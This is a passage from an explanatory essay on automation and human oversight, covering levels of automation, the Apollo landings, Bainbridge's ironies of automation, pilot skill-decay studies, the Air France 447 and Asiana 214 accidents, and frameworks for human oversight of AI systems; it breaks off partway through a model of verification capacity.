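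A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the machine is doing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. These match the steps of the pilot's feedback loop in the heading example. A machine can have a high level of automation at one stage and a low level at another. The Andrea Doria's radar automated only the first stage. A modern marine radar also automates the analysis by calculating the other ship's course, but an officer still decides whether to turn.

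"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" (2000) recommends that designers choose each level of automation mainly by its effects on the operator, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The paper's secondary criteria are how reliable the automation is and how much damage a wrong action could do.

The table places four systems on these stages. The autopilot is in heading mode.

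| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial horizon | High: senses pitch and bank | Low: draws a picture that the pilot interprets | None | None |
| Autopilot | High: measures the heading | High: calculates the error | High for the bank angle, none for the heading itself | High: moves the control surfaces |
| Collision-avoidance system | High: tracks nearby aircraft | High: predicts how close they will come | High: selects a climb or descent | None on most airliners; on some, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre |
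| General-purpose AI model | Varies: uses what the user supplies, and sometimes searches for more | High: summarises, compares and explains | High: can produce a single finished answer | Varies: none if the user acts on the answer, high if the model can operate other software |

The ratings depend on how broadly one defines the task. The autopilot scores high at every stage of holding a heading, but if the task is getting the passengers to Rome, it makes hardly any of the decisions.

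Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, claim that generative AI (learned systems that produce text, images or code) automates all four stages at once. They call the fourth stage "action specification", whereas in the 2000 model it means carrying the action out. A model that writes a repair procedure meets only the newer definition, because a mechanic still has to do the repair. An AI agent that edits files and runs programs meets both definitions.

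An autopilot already automates all four stages when it holds a heading. Pak and colleagues have a stronger case for novelty when they describe nearly a billion people, most of them untrained, using generative AI for almost any kind of task. Their claim is about how to classify the technology, and they don't present it as evidence of how well people perform with it. The known effects of automation come from trained operators doing restricted jobs, and they leave open whether the same effects will appear with generative AI.

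### Who flew the Apollo landings

The Moon landings are a good test of these schemes because the lander's computer could fly the whole landing. The historian David Mindell's *Digital Apollo* describes how the commander of each of the six landings took control from the computer and landed with his hand on the stick. Mindell says in MIT News' *Robots and us* that the missions were originally expected to be fully automatic, with the astronauts as passengers.

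The stick still worked through the computer, so this was not a return to manual flying. *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned* (Ragsdale, 2019), a memo on guidance, navigation and control for future landings, describes the five programs available for the descent.

| Program | What the computer did | What the commander could do |
|---|---|---|
| P63, braking | Slowed the lander from orbital speed, down to about 7,300 feet | Check the progress, or take over |
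| P64, approach | Flew towards a point 100 feet above the landing site | Move the landing site by tilting the stick |
| P65, automatic landing | Stopped any horizontal motion and descended at 3 feet a second | Watch, or change to P66 |
| P66, landing with automatic throttle | Held the descent rate that the commander had selected | Tilt the lander, and change the descent rate by 1 foot a second per click of a switch |
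| P67, manual landing | Left the throttle to the commander | Control both tilt and throttle |

During P64, the computer displayed an angle, which the other astronaut read aloud. The commander lined up two scales etched on his window and looked along that angle to see where the lander was heading. If he didn't like the spot, he tilted the stick, and the computer flew towards a new one. The computer calculated and flew the path, while the commander judged whether the ground was suitable for landing, because the lander had no sensor for this.

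Apollo 11 landed about 4 miles beyond its target because of a navigation error, and its path led to a steep crater surrounded by boulders the size of cars. At 700 feet, Neil Armstrong took control of the lander's attitude and flew on across the crater. At 400 feet, he clicked the descent-rate switch, which started P66. He touched down at about 2 feet a second, 20 seconds before he would have had to abort. Ragsdale thinks the lander would probably have crashed under P65, the automatic landing program, which had no means of avoiding boulders. But Armstrong could also have kept moving the landing site in P64, the approach program, so the episode is better evidence that a person was needed to choose the landing spot than to control the lander's tilt.

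All six commanders landed in P66 and kept the automatic throttle because steering the lander also affected its descent. To move or stop horizontally, the commander had to tilt the lander so that part of the engine's thrust pushed sideways. At 20 degrees of tilt, only 94 per cent of the thrust acts upward. If the engine had been just supporting the lander's weight before the tilt, then without more thrust the descent rate would increase by about 3 feet per second every ten seconds, which was the entire rate planned for touchdown. In P66 the computer corrected the thrust, so the commander could concentrate on where to go. Simulations had shown that P67 gave the pilot too much to do, and NASA abandoned it before Apollo 11.

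No single level, not even an average, describes this arrangement. In P66 the computer adjusted the throttle without asking for approval, which puts that function at level 7 or higher, although the commander set the descent rate it maintained. The choice of landing site was close to level 1. Control of the tilt was mixed, because the commander used the stick to set a rate of rotation, and the control system fired the thrusters to produce it and then held the new attitude.

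Mindell says that the computer allowed a less automated spacecraft, "closer to the perfect 5" on Sheridan's scale. In an Inverse interview, *The case for the steering wheel and against truly driverless cars*, he defines the perfect 5 as the user's freedom to move up and down the scale as circumstances change, rather than as half automation. Apollo 11 only partly met this ideal, since a commander who had selected P66 could not go back to P65. Eyles's *LGC Astronaut Interfaces During Landing Luminary 1D* documents a later version of the software that let the crew switch P66 between automatic and manual.

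Switching between levels of automation can also be risky. On the third Space Shuttle flight, the automatic landing system flew the approach down to about 125 feet. When the pilot switched to manual control, the Shuttle oscillated severely, which Ragsdale attributes to the pilot's corrections.

### Whether automation replaces a share of the work

All of these schemes divide work between people and machines. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that automation also transforms the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so no list of who does what can predict the result. They reject the assumption, which such schemes can suggest, that the machine takes its share and leaves the rest unchanged. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for Fitts's list.)

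If a job takes *W* hours and a machine takes over a fraction *f* of it, simple substitution leaves the operator with (1 − *f*)*W*. In practice the operator has

(1 − *f*)*W* + *S*

where *S* is the new work of teaching and monitoring the machine. The flight management computer took over calculations that navigators used to do, but it also gave pilots a keyboard and a new kind of error, as the crew near Cali discovered. The timing of *S* matters as much as its size. The computer saves work in the cruise, when the crew has little to do, and adds work when a controller changes the runway shortly before landing and someone has to retype the approach. Earl Wiener, who had warned about over-reliance on backup alarms, called this "clumsy automation".

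Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) extend the objection to the levels in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. The myths they reject include the ideas that autonomy has only one dimension, that its levels are clearly separate and that more autonomous machines are simple substitutes for people. The Apollo landings are evidence against the first two.

A defender of levels can accept much of this. Parasuraman and colleagues had written that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which is why they told designers to look at its effects on the operator. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and automation "get along together". That question is useful, but a designer must still decide whether a diversion system should wait for the crew's approval, which is exactly the choice between levels 5 and 6. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages &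 Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can answer some of the doubts about its value in design. Levels also let researchers keep the task the same, change the level and measure the effect on the operator.

Designers still produce new scales, including EASA's for aviation AI. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a developer could require a very capable agent to wait for approval. Naming the person's role partly answers Dekker and Woods's objection because it draws attention to the work that person will have to do, but it gives little indication of how hard that work is. An approver who can investigate each request when two arrive an hour would have only 18 seconds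 for each if 200 arrived.

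## Whether people can monitor automation and take over from it

Supervisory control works only if the operator notices when the automation goes wrong and can take over when it stops. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation weakens both abilities in the people it leaves in charge. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Strauch's 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, places her paper in the aftermath of Three Mile Island, when managers, designers and regulators wanted to remove operators from such systems to eliminate human error. Bainbridge thought the attempt would create new problems. According to *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*, an editorial for the paper's fortieth anniversary, researchers still cite her paper in reply to calls for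 full automation, including automation by AI.

### Bainbridge's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify.
2. Operators keep whatever is left, chiefly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
3. People are bad at watching for events that hardly ever happen.
4. Skills that operators don't use decay, and new operators may never acquire them.
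5. Takeover comes when the situation is hardest.

Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to eliminate them from the system, but they can only automate tasks they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and designers may give little thought to helping the operator do them.

People struggle to monitor automation for long periods. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Monitoring is also difficult when the computer makes better decisions than the operator. The operator can't check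 the decisions as fast as the computer makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable, even though the designers may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

Bainbridge argued that operators lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of monitoring, a former expert may have lost this sense of timing and control the process like a beginner. The ability to diagnose faults also fades, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later recruits would not have.

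Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal operation requires and an up-to-date picture of the process. In manual plants, operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture, but someone who takes over from an automatic system in a hurry can't do that. Researchers call operators *out of the loop* when they have lost track of what the automation and the process are doing.

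Bainbridge concludes that automation may expand the problems with the human operator rather than eliminate them. The more advanced the system, "the more crucial may be the contribution of the human operator".

Parts of this conclusion do not depend on every premise. People who watch badly are unreliable monitors even with perfect skills, and an alarm that always sounds does not make them reliable at takeover if their skills have decayed. A difficult situation makes a poor takeover worse, but a sufficiently rusty operator could fail even in an easy one. The whole argument depends on designers leaving monitoring and takeover to people, and on the unstated premise that automation will sometimes fail in ways that no other machine can handle.

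Bainbridge knew that the last condition does not always hold. If a plant is simple and cheap to shut down, she recommended shutting it down automatically. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, however much it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not exist. Aircraft are a harder case because nobody can shut them down in the air.

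### Missed failures and automation bias

The best-known vigilance study, by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, grew out of the work of wartime radar operators. People watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and had to report its occasional double steps. They missed roughly 15 per cent of these in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. The decline is large enough to matter in a control room, but far too small to support Bainbridge's claim that monitoring for unlikely events is "humanly impossible".

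People who supervise automation usually have other work at the same time. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues gave 24 adults three tasks on one screen. The participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed an aircraft's fuel by hand, and supervised a program that monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in each ten-minute block. The program corrected most of the malfunctions, and the participants had ten seconds to catch each one it missed.

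Half the participants had a program of constant reliability, which always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some of them and 9 for the others. For the remaining participants, the program alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in every later one. On average, people with the changeable program caught about 82 per cent of the failures, and those with the constant program caught about 33 per cent. The researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up.

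*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments of this kind with 40 people. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the program was. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were attending to the manual tasks.

Researchers call this *complacency*, which is a little unfair to participants who had been told to concentrate on the other two tasks. It may be sensible to look less often at something that seldom needs attention. If so, people whose program missed seven malfunctions in each block should have watched more closely than people whose program missed two, but the study found no significant difference between them. With 24 people split into four groups, this is a weak test. The failure rates were also very high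 by aviation standards. Even the better program missed 12 malfunctions an hour, whereas an airline pilot may go years without a serious autopilot failure. The researchers suspected complacency would also be a problem with nearly perfect automation, but did not test this.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong and to miss what it fails to flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students fly a simulated aircraft with or without an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events with the same instruments but no aid.

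Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. If that is right, telling crews after an accident to monitor more carefully is unlikely to achieve much by itself.

### What pilots forget

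Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Only two ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, which shows pilots which control movements to make. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight management computer, although all had trained to do it early in their careers.

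Their hands had forgotten little. During the arrival and approach, turning off the automation made no statistically significant difference to how well the pilots held their course, speed and altitude. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires:

| Task without the usual automation | Pilots who went wrong |
|---|---|
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
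| Recognise the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude for the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Hold heading with a faulty heading indicator | 6 of 16 |
| Avoid a stall warning when every airspeed reading was wrong | 15 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation test without an error. In the tests with faulty instruments, the researchers secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify a failure. Almost every pilot still said that something was wrong, but about a third did not check a faulty altimeter or heading indicator against the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit. Pilots who said they practised such failures in their airline's training did no better than the rest.

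The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. When the flight management computer was navigating, 20 per cent of the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight, compared with 5 per cent when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills only if they follow along while the computer navigates, instead of thinking about something else.

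The experiment can't establish this. With 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and less able pilots may be more prone to daydreaming. Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the study found weaknesses but can't show whether their skills had declined. The copilot was also working with the researchers and offered no advice, whereas a real colleague might have caught some of the errors. In Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014), John Hansman of MIT calls the sample size reasonable given how expensive such simulators are, but the estimate is still imprecise.

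Other studies are less reassuring about manual control. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reports that 30 airline pilots performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence when they flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, describes a 2014 experiment in which the airline chose pilots at random and rostered them for the test, because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. Late in a simulated night flight, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilots had to follow the instrument landing system's beams by hand.

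| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 27 | 30 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Average years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Exceeded the licensing limits | 7 (25.9%) | 2 (6.7%) |

With groups this small, chance would produce a gap as wide as the one in the last row about 7 per cent of the time. But the captains' average deviations were more than twice as large, a difference far too big to attribute to chance. Different scoring explains part of the disagreement with Casner's result. Haslbeck and colleagues failed a pilot whose needle moved one dot from the centre, while Casner and colleagues counted an error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, normally about two dots out.

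The captains were also older, flew a heavier aircraft and had left flight school 20 years earlier, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of recent practice. Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, partly addressed this by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet predicted performance best, and recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school. But the fleets also differ in other ways, such as the type of aircraft and the pattern of night flights and time zones.

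These results support the premise that unused skills decay, but they don't show that the autopilot is the cause. A pilot who makes three landings a month would get little landing practice even in an aircraft with no automation. This hardly matters for Bainbridge's argument, because an operator who lacks practice will be rusty whatever the reason.

Regulators have accepted the concern that people lose skills when they rely on automation, and some require practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that the FAA encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often, and that government auditors found in 2016 that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient. The paper also cites a fall in doctors' unaided detection rates after their clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy, but concludes that none of the evidence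 isolates the mechanism.

### Better routine performance, worse recovery

Monitoring a system instead of controlling it can harm performance even when skills are fresh. In an early experiment that Strauch describes, Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel found that people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller. A person at the controls has extra evidence of a failure, because a faulty system responds differently to the same control movement.

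*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over later stages of the work or did more within a stage. With more automation, routine performance clearly improved and workload tended to fall, but people were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely to appear when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. On a ship, an example would be a system that chooses the turn, rather than a radar that only calculates another ship's course.

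The analysis gives Bainbridge's conclusion its broadest experimental support, though most of the experiments used simplified laboratory tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. The size of the effect in a laboratory may not carry over to experienced crews, who can rely on procedures, alarms and one another.

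### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

Writers on automation often cite two airline accidents as proof that pilots have forgotten how to fly. Haslbeck and colleagues present both as signs of inadequate manual skill. The official reports describe a mixture of three faults, which need different remedies:

| Fault | What the pilot lacks | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost awareness | A correct picture of what the aircraft is doing | Clearer displays and warnings, and closer monitoring |
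| Misunderstood mode | A correct idea of what the automation will do | Simpler modes, and training in how they work |
| Lost skill | The ability to diagnose the problem or fly the aircraft | Practice |

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, and one of the two co-pilots took the controls. Keeping the same pitch and power would have kept the aircraft safe, but he pulled the nose up, according to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigators. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but nobody in the cockpit mentioned a stall. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, yet the pilot kept pulling back for most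 of the descent. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that the plane had stalled, an example of lost awareness. The instruments made the stall harder to recognize. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

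The co-pilots also lacked skills, because they had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. Bainbridge had warned that later generations of operators might never form such skills. Confusion about the computers' mode may also have contributed. The loss of airspeed data had switched off their protection against stalling, and although the other co-pilot read out a message about this, nobody knows whether the pilot at the controls took it in.

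Fifteen of Casner's 16 pilots also got a stall warning when their airspeed readings failed. Fourteen of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning, so even pilots who struggled to diagnose the fault usually made the correct first movement. But they were in a simulator and expected to be tested.

The Asiana accident is the clearer case of a misunderstood mode. On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in good weather and was too high. According to the NTSB's 2014 report, the pilot selected an autopilot mode for changing altitude, and the aircraft began to climb because the target altitude had been set above it in case the approach was abandoned. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. After this sequence, the automatic throttle stops controlling airspeed and leaves the levers where the pilot put them, but he believed it would still maintain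 the speed.

The target speed was 137 knots, but the aircraft slowed to about 103. The three pilots in the cockpit, including an instructor, noticed too late to climb away. The aircraft struck the seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died. A wrong belief about the throttle explains why nobody added power, but not why the pilots were so slow to notice the airspeed, which was displayed in front of them throughout. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It also found that Asiana discouraged manual flying on ordinary flights, and that with more practice the pilot would probably have noticed the falling speed and added power. Practice can evidently improve awareness as well as control, so it is difficult to say how much poor monitoring and weak manual flying skills each contributed.

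### Whether falling accident rates refute Bainbridge

Airliners became much safer while they were becoming more automated. Airbus publishes *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, which groups jets into four generations. Editions from the late 2010s give approximately these averages:

| Generation | Typical equipment | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| First | Dials and early autopilots | 3 |
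| Second | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 0.7 |
| Third | Electronic displays and flight management computers | 0.2 |
| Fourth | Fly-by-wire with limits on the pilot's commands | 0.1 |

Automation doesn't explain the whole improvement. The early jets flew mostly in decades with poorer air traffic control, weather forecasting and crew training, and newer aircraft also have more reliable engines and better terrain warnings. Newer generations have lower rates even in the same years, but wealthier airlines with better maintenance tend to buy newer aircraft. Airbus sells fourth-generation aircraft, so it has an interest in how the categories look. Even so, automation probably didn't make flying more dangerous overall, since the rate fell about thirtyfold.

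Bainbridge's argument doesn't require that it did. If the automation needs rescuing on a fraction *f* of flights, and crews fail in a fraction *m* of those rescues, the accident rate from failed takeovers is

*f* × *m*

Suppose that crews of an older aircraft must take over to prevent an accident once in 10,000 flights, and fail once in 100 attempts. That gives one accident per million flights. If crews of a newer aircraft must take over only once in a million flights but, being out of practice, fail once in ten attempts, the rate is 0.1 per million. Flying has become ten times safer even though crews have become ten times worse at taking over. The accident record therefore counts against the stronger claim that automation makes systems less safe on balance, but not against any of the five premises.

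The same figures illustrate Bainbridge's point that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, which she called perhaps the final irony. A pilot who makes 12,000 flights in a career would expect to meet the older aircraft's failure about once. With the newer aircraft, the chance of meeting it during a career of that length is about 1 per cent, so hardly any pilot would learn to handle it on the job.

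### Norman on feedback

In *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman blamed inadequate feedback rather than automation itself. He cited the China Airlines 747 that rolled over above the Pacific in 1985. After an engine lost power, the autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it no longer could, without showing the crew how much it was correcting. Norman argued that a human co-pilot would probably have remarked that the aircraft kept pulling to one side, and he thought automation should give the crew the same kind of continuous feedback.

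His reply concerns the premises that people monitor automation poorly and are unprepared when they have to take over. Much of the evidence supports him. The Air France stall warning stopped sounding in a deep stall, and in Parasuraman's 1992 experiment, a green "OK" light stayed on when the program missed a malfunction. Bainbridge herself had written that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

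Feedback helps less when skills decay. The long-haul captains in the Haslbeck experiment could see exactly how far they were from the beam but still followed it less accurately. Better displays could even hinder learning. Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn about a process from a display so clear that they never had to think about it.

### The value of human variability

In *The ironies of human factors*, Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker call variation in human performance "an indispensable asset". Designers automate because they see this variation as a source of error, a view Hollnagel and Dekker dispute. Work never matches the designers' picture of it, and systems function because people adapt to the difference. In one hospital study Hollnagel and Dekker cite, anaesthetic teams had to reassign the channels of a new monitoring system and rearrange its screens before every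 heart bypass operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so routinely that they called the result the "normal" screen.

Operators therefore do more than the monitoring and takeover that designers leave to them. They also repair the design in small ways every day, and some of that work may keep their knowledge fresh. But rearranging a screen doesn't give pilots practice in recovering from a stall, so the premise that unused skills deteriorate still holds. Variation in what people do can also cause harm, as it did when the Air France pilot pulled the nose up. Hollnagel and Dekker make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often people's adaptations prevent accidents or cause them. Accident investigators can't easily supply those figures, because a successful adaptation seldom leaves anything to investigate.

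## What human oversight requires

Even a pilot with perfect attention and fresh skills could have stopped MCAS only on the aircraft they were flying. After the second 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, aviation authorities around the world grounded the whole fleet, and the FAA kept it out of US service for 20 months.

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, stop or correct an automated system and answer for it. One part is supervisory control, in which a pilot or reactor operator at the controls sets targets, monitors the system and intervenes. Oversight also includes licensing operators, auditing equipment, investigating accidents and withdrawing a system from use.

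*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, people watch individual outputs and correct them before they do harm. In systemic oversight, they look for patterns across many cases and redesign or retrain the system. In compliance oversight, they enforce laws and contracts. On the 737 MAX, crews provided real-time oversight, Boeing's engineers and accident investigators could compare flights, and the FAA could ground the aircraft.

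Extra layers of oversight don't help if the people in them hesitate to act. In December 2018, between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if MCAS wasn't fixed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing an overseer is not enough. They tried out their framework by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This exposed some unclear roles, but they didn't measure whether using the framework prevented any harm.

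### Approving decisions and correcting them

People often describe an operator as "in the loop" or "on the loop" without agreeing on what the phrases mean. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them by what happens if the person does nothing. When human involvement is *constitutive*, the system cannot reach a decision without the person. When it is *corrective*, the system decides by default, and the person can prevent, change or override the result.

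The boundary falls between levels 5 and 6 of the automation scale, where the computer no longer needs the crew's approval and acts unless they cancel. On the scale, this is one more step, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of role the crew has.

Baum and Laux count a human role as oversight only if it is corrective. A manager who has to click "approve" on every decision is part of the process rather than an overseer of it, and one who clicks without looking checks nothing. They define a human overseer as someone who is prepared for the job and can consciously monitor the system, intervening where necessary to reduce its risks substantially.

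This may seem unfair to a careful approver, who can prevent harm by refusing. Baum and Laux reply that one person can both take part in a decision and oversee the system. A doctor takes part when she signs a computer-written report, and oversees the software when she questions its findings. But the roles can conflict, because someone who has to keep the work moving finds it harder to judge it with detachment. They suggest adding an independent reviewer at another layer when nobody else can oversee the work as it happens.

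The classification also depends on the decision in question. A car might need the driver's approval to change lanes but choose its own route unless the driver objects. In an emergency, it brakes too quickly for the driver to correct it. Someone can still set the braking sensitivity beforehand, or adjust it after reviewing a month of braking events. Baum and Laux call these *anticipatory* and *asynchronous* correction. They affect how the car will brake in future but can't reverse a particular decision as the car makes it.

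### Five conditions for effective oversight

To catch an error, an overseer needs information about what the system is doing, the competence to interpret it, enough time, the authority to change the outcome and a motive to do so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a different list, by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, which has four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The self-control condition rules out an overseer who is exhausted or drunk, which the first list does only if competence includes being fit for work on the day.

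Suppose a hospital uses software that checks head scans for bleeding and decides which patients a specialist should see first, and a doctor oversees the software. One night it gives low priority to a patient with a bleed, and the doctor has all but one of the things that oversight requires.

| Missing condition | Why the error gets through |
|---|---|
| Information | The doctor sees the list of priorities but not the scans, so nothing looks wrong |
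| Competence | The doctor sees the scan but has never learned to recognise a small bleed |
| Time | Sixty scans arrive in an hour, and a proper look at each takes five minutes |
| Authority | The doctor sees the bleed, but only a colleague who is off duty until morning can change the priority |
| Motive | The hospital rewards quick approval and demands a written report for every disagreement, so the doctor lets the priority stand |

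The patient waits in all five cases, although the hospital can truthfully tell an inspector that a doctor oversees the software. If each condition held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). In practice, the conditions tend to fail together. A rushed doctor also looks at less information and has more reason to agree with the software, so oversight is likely to be weakest on the busiest nights.

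Accidents rarely involve the failure of only one condition. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked information about the valve, but they had also been poorly trained. The case of the Karlsruhe controller who saw two aircraft converging over Überlingen comes closer to a single failure. He understood the danger and wanted to stop it, but he had no working means of doing so because he couldn't get through to Zurich by telephone.

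Overseers' time and motivation are easy to neglect because they depend on how an employer organises the work. Faas and colleagues asked four groups of three people to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted clearer responsibilities and a meaningful part in the work. The study explored what people wanted from the job, so it can't establish how much motivation would improve an overseer's detection rate.

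### How pilots and reactor operators stay in practice

Skills can fade without anyone noticing, as the simulator tests of airline pilots suggest. US regulators therefore set minimum amounts of recent practice for pilots and reactor operators:

| | Airline pilots | Reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter |
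| What counts | Flights, or sessions in an approved simulator | Shifts in a crew position that requires a licence |
| Return after a lapse | Three take-offs and landings under a check pilot | 40 hours of supervised shift work |

Under the pilots' rule, *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a pilot who falls below the minimum must practise more than routine flying before returning. The supervised session must include a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and an instrument approach to the lowest limit at which the airline may land. The check pilot can add other manoeuvres before certifying the pilot as proficient.

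The airline rule doesn't mention flying by hand, so a pilot could meet it while using the autopilot from shortly after take-off until shortly before landing. For pilots in command at smaller commuter and charter operators, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications* requires landings as "sole manipulator of the flight controls". The airline rule lacks this phrase, though the phrase is obviously meant to distinguish one pilot's landings from a colleague's rather than from the autopilot's.

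Three landings may also not be enough. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck's simulator experiment had been landing more than three times as often as the US rule requires, yet about a quarter of them exceeded the licensing limits when they had to fly an approach by hand.

*Operators' Licenses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires reactor operators to work at least 56 or 60 hours a quarter, and counts only work for which the operator is actually responsible on the shift. Most of those hours are presumably quiet, so they give little practice in emergencies. Gan and Gan point out that operators must also pass an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events annually, using a simulator where necessary. This combination is stronger than a count of hours alone, because it tests whether the practice has worked.

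In 2013, the FAA only advised airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and training, and a joint government and industry group made a similar recommendation later that year. But according to Gan and Gan, the 2016 audit of the agency also found that it was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Without that figure, the agency couldn't know whether airlines had followed its advice or whether the advice had improved pilots' flying.

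### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan define *verification capacity* as people's ability to detect a specified error without the automated checker, and they model how an organisation might lose it. Their definition is based on performance, whereas a minimum number of landings or shifts doesn't specify how well people must perform when the automation stops.

In the model, reviewers look for one kind of error with the help of a checker that occasionally stops working. They can wrongly flag no more than 5 per cent of sound items. Their total evidence *E* has three parts:

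*E* = 0.25 + *K* + *G*

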